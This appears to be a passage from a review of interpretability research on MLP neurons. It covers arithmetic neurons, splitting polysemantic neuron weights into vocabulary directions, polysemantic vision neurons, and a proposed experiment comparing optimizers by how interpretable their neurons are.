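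Arithmetic is one exception. According to Shilov and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that 28 neurons in one layer of the same model add numbers and also help with questions about months, weekdays and hours. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

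The baseline in this study doesn't test the neuron axes either. The comparison with random groups of neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters, but testing whether neurons are better building blocks than random directions would require repeating the whole search with rotated coordinates. The "an" group would probably still do better than random directions, since six of them are unlikely to replace 86,000 neurons on thousands of texts.

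### Several meanings in one neuron

Even a neuron with a clear role may need more than one description. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into several directions. They looked for directions whose projections onto the model's vocabulary have high kurtosis, meaning that each direction is strongly related to a few words and hardly at all to the rest.

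Removing one of the directions found within a neuron's weights disabled the neuron's response to particular inputs or its promotion of particular concepts. Descriptions that combined several directions beat descriptions based on the neuron's activations by a factor of two to three in direct comparisons. The method rotates directions within one neuron's weights and doesn't mix different neurons, so it can't show whether neurons are better than rotated ones. The results do suggest that a neuron is often a natural starting point for analysis, but that the analysis should go on to examine the directions within it.

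Vision networks also contain neurons like this. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) examined a ResNet-50, the architecture in which rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. They found neurons whose most strongly activating images fell into several distinct, nameable groups, much more often in later layers. So neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions even though many of them have several meanings.

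### The missing comparison between optimizers

No published study appears to compare how interpretable neurons are in models trained with different optimizers. The closest work is about which features a model learns, not which neurons represent them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that Muon learns all features at an equal rate, while gradient descent learns the strongest first. It also reports that a two-layer transformer trained with Muon failed to extrapolate to related but unseen data, while one trained with gradient descent succeeded. These differences could affect neurons, but the paper doesn't measure how interpretable the neurons are.

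In an MLP's hidden layer, the optimizer may matter less than the activation function. The representations in Bird's autoencoders aligned with the activation function's axes under gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. But Adam might strengthen or weaken that alignment. It tends to take steps of similar size in every coordinate, which could even spread a feature over more neurons.

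To test whether the optimizer helps make neurons meaningful, one could train the same transformer with Adam and with a rotation-equivariant optimizer until both reach the same loss, then score how easy it is to describe the neurons and a random rotation of them in each model. The comparison should use the gap between the scores for neurons and rotated directions, because an optimizer could make every direction in a layer easier to describe without giving the neurons any advantage.
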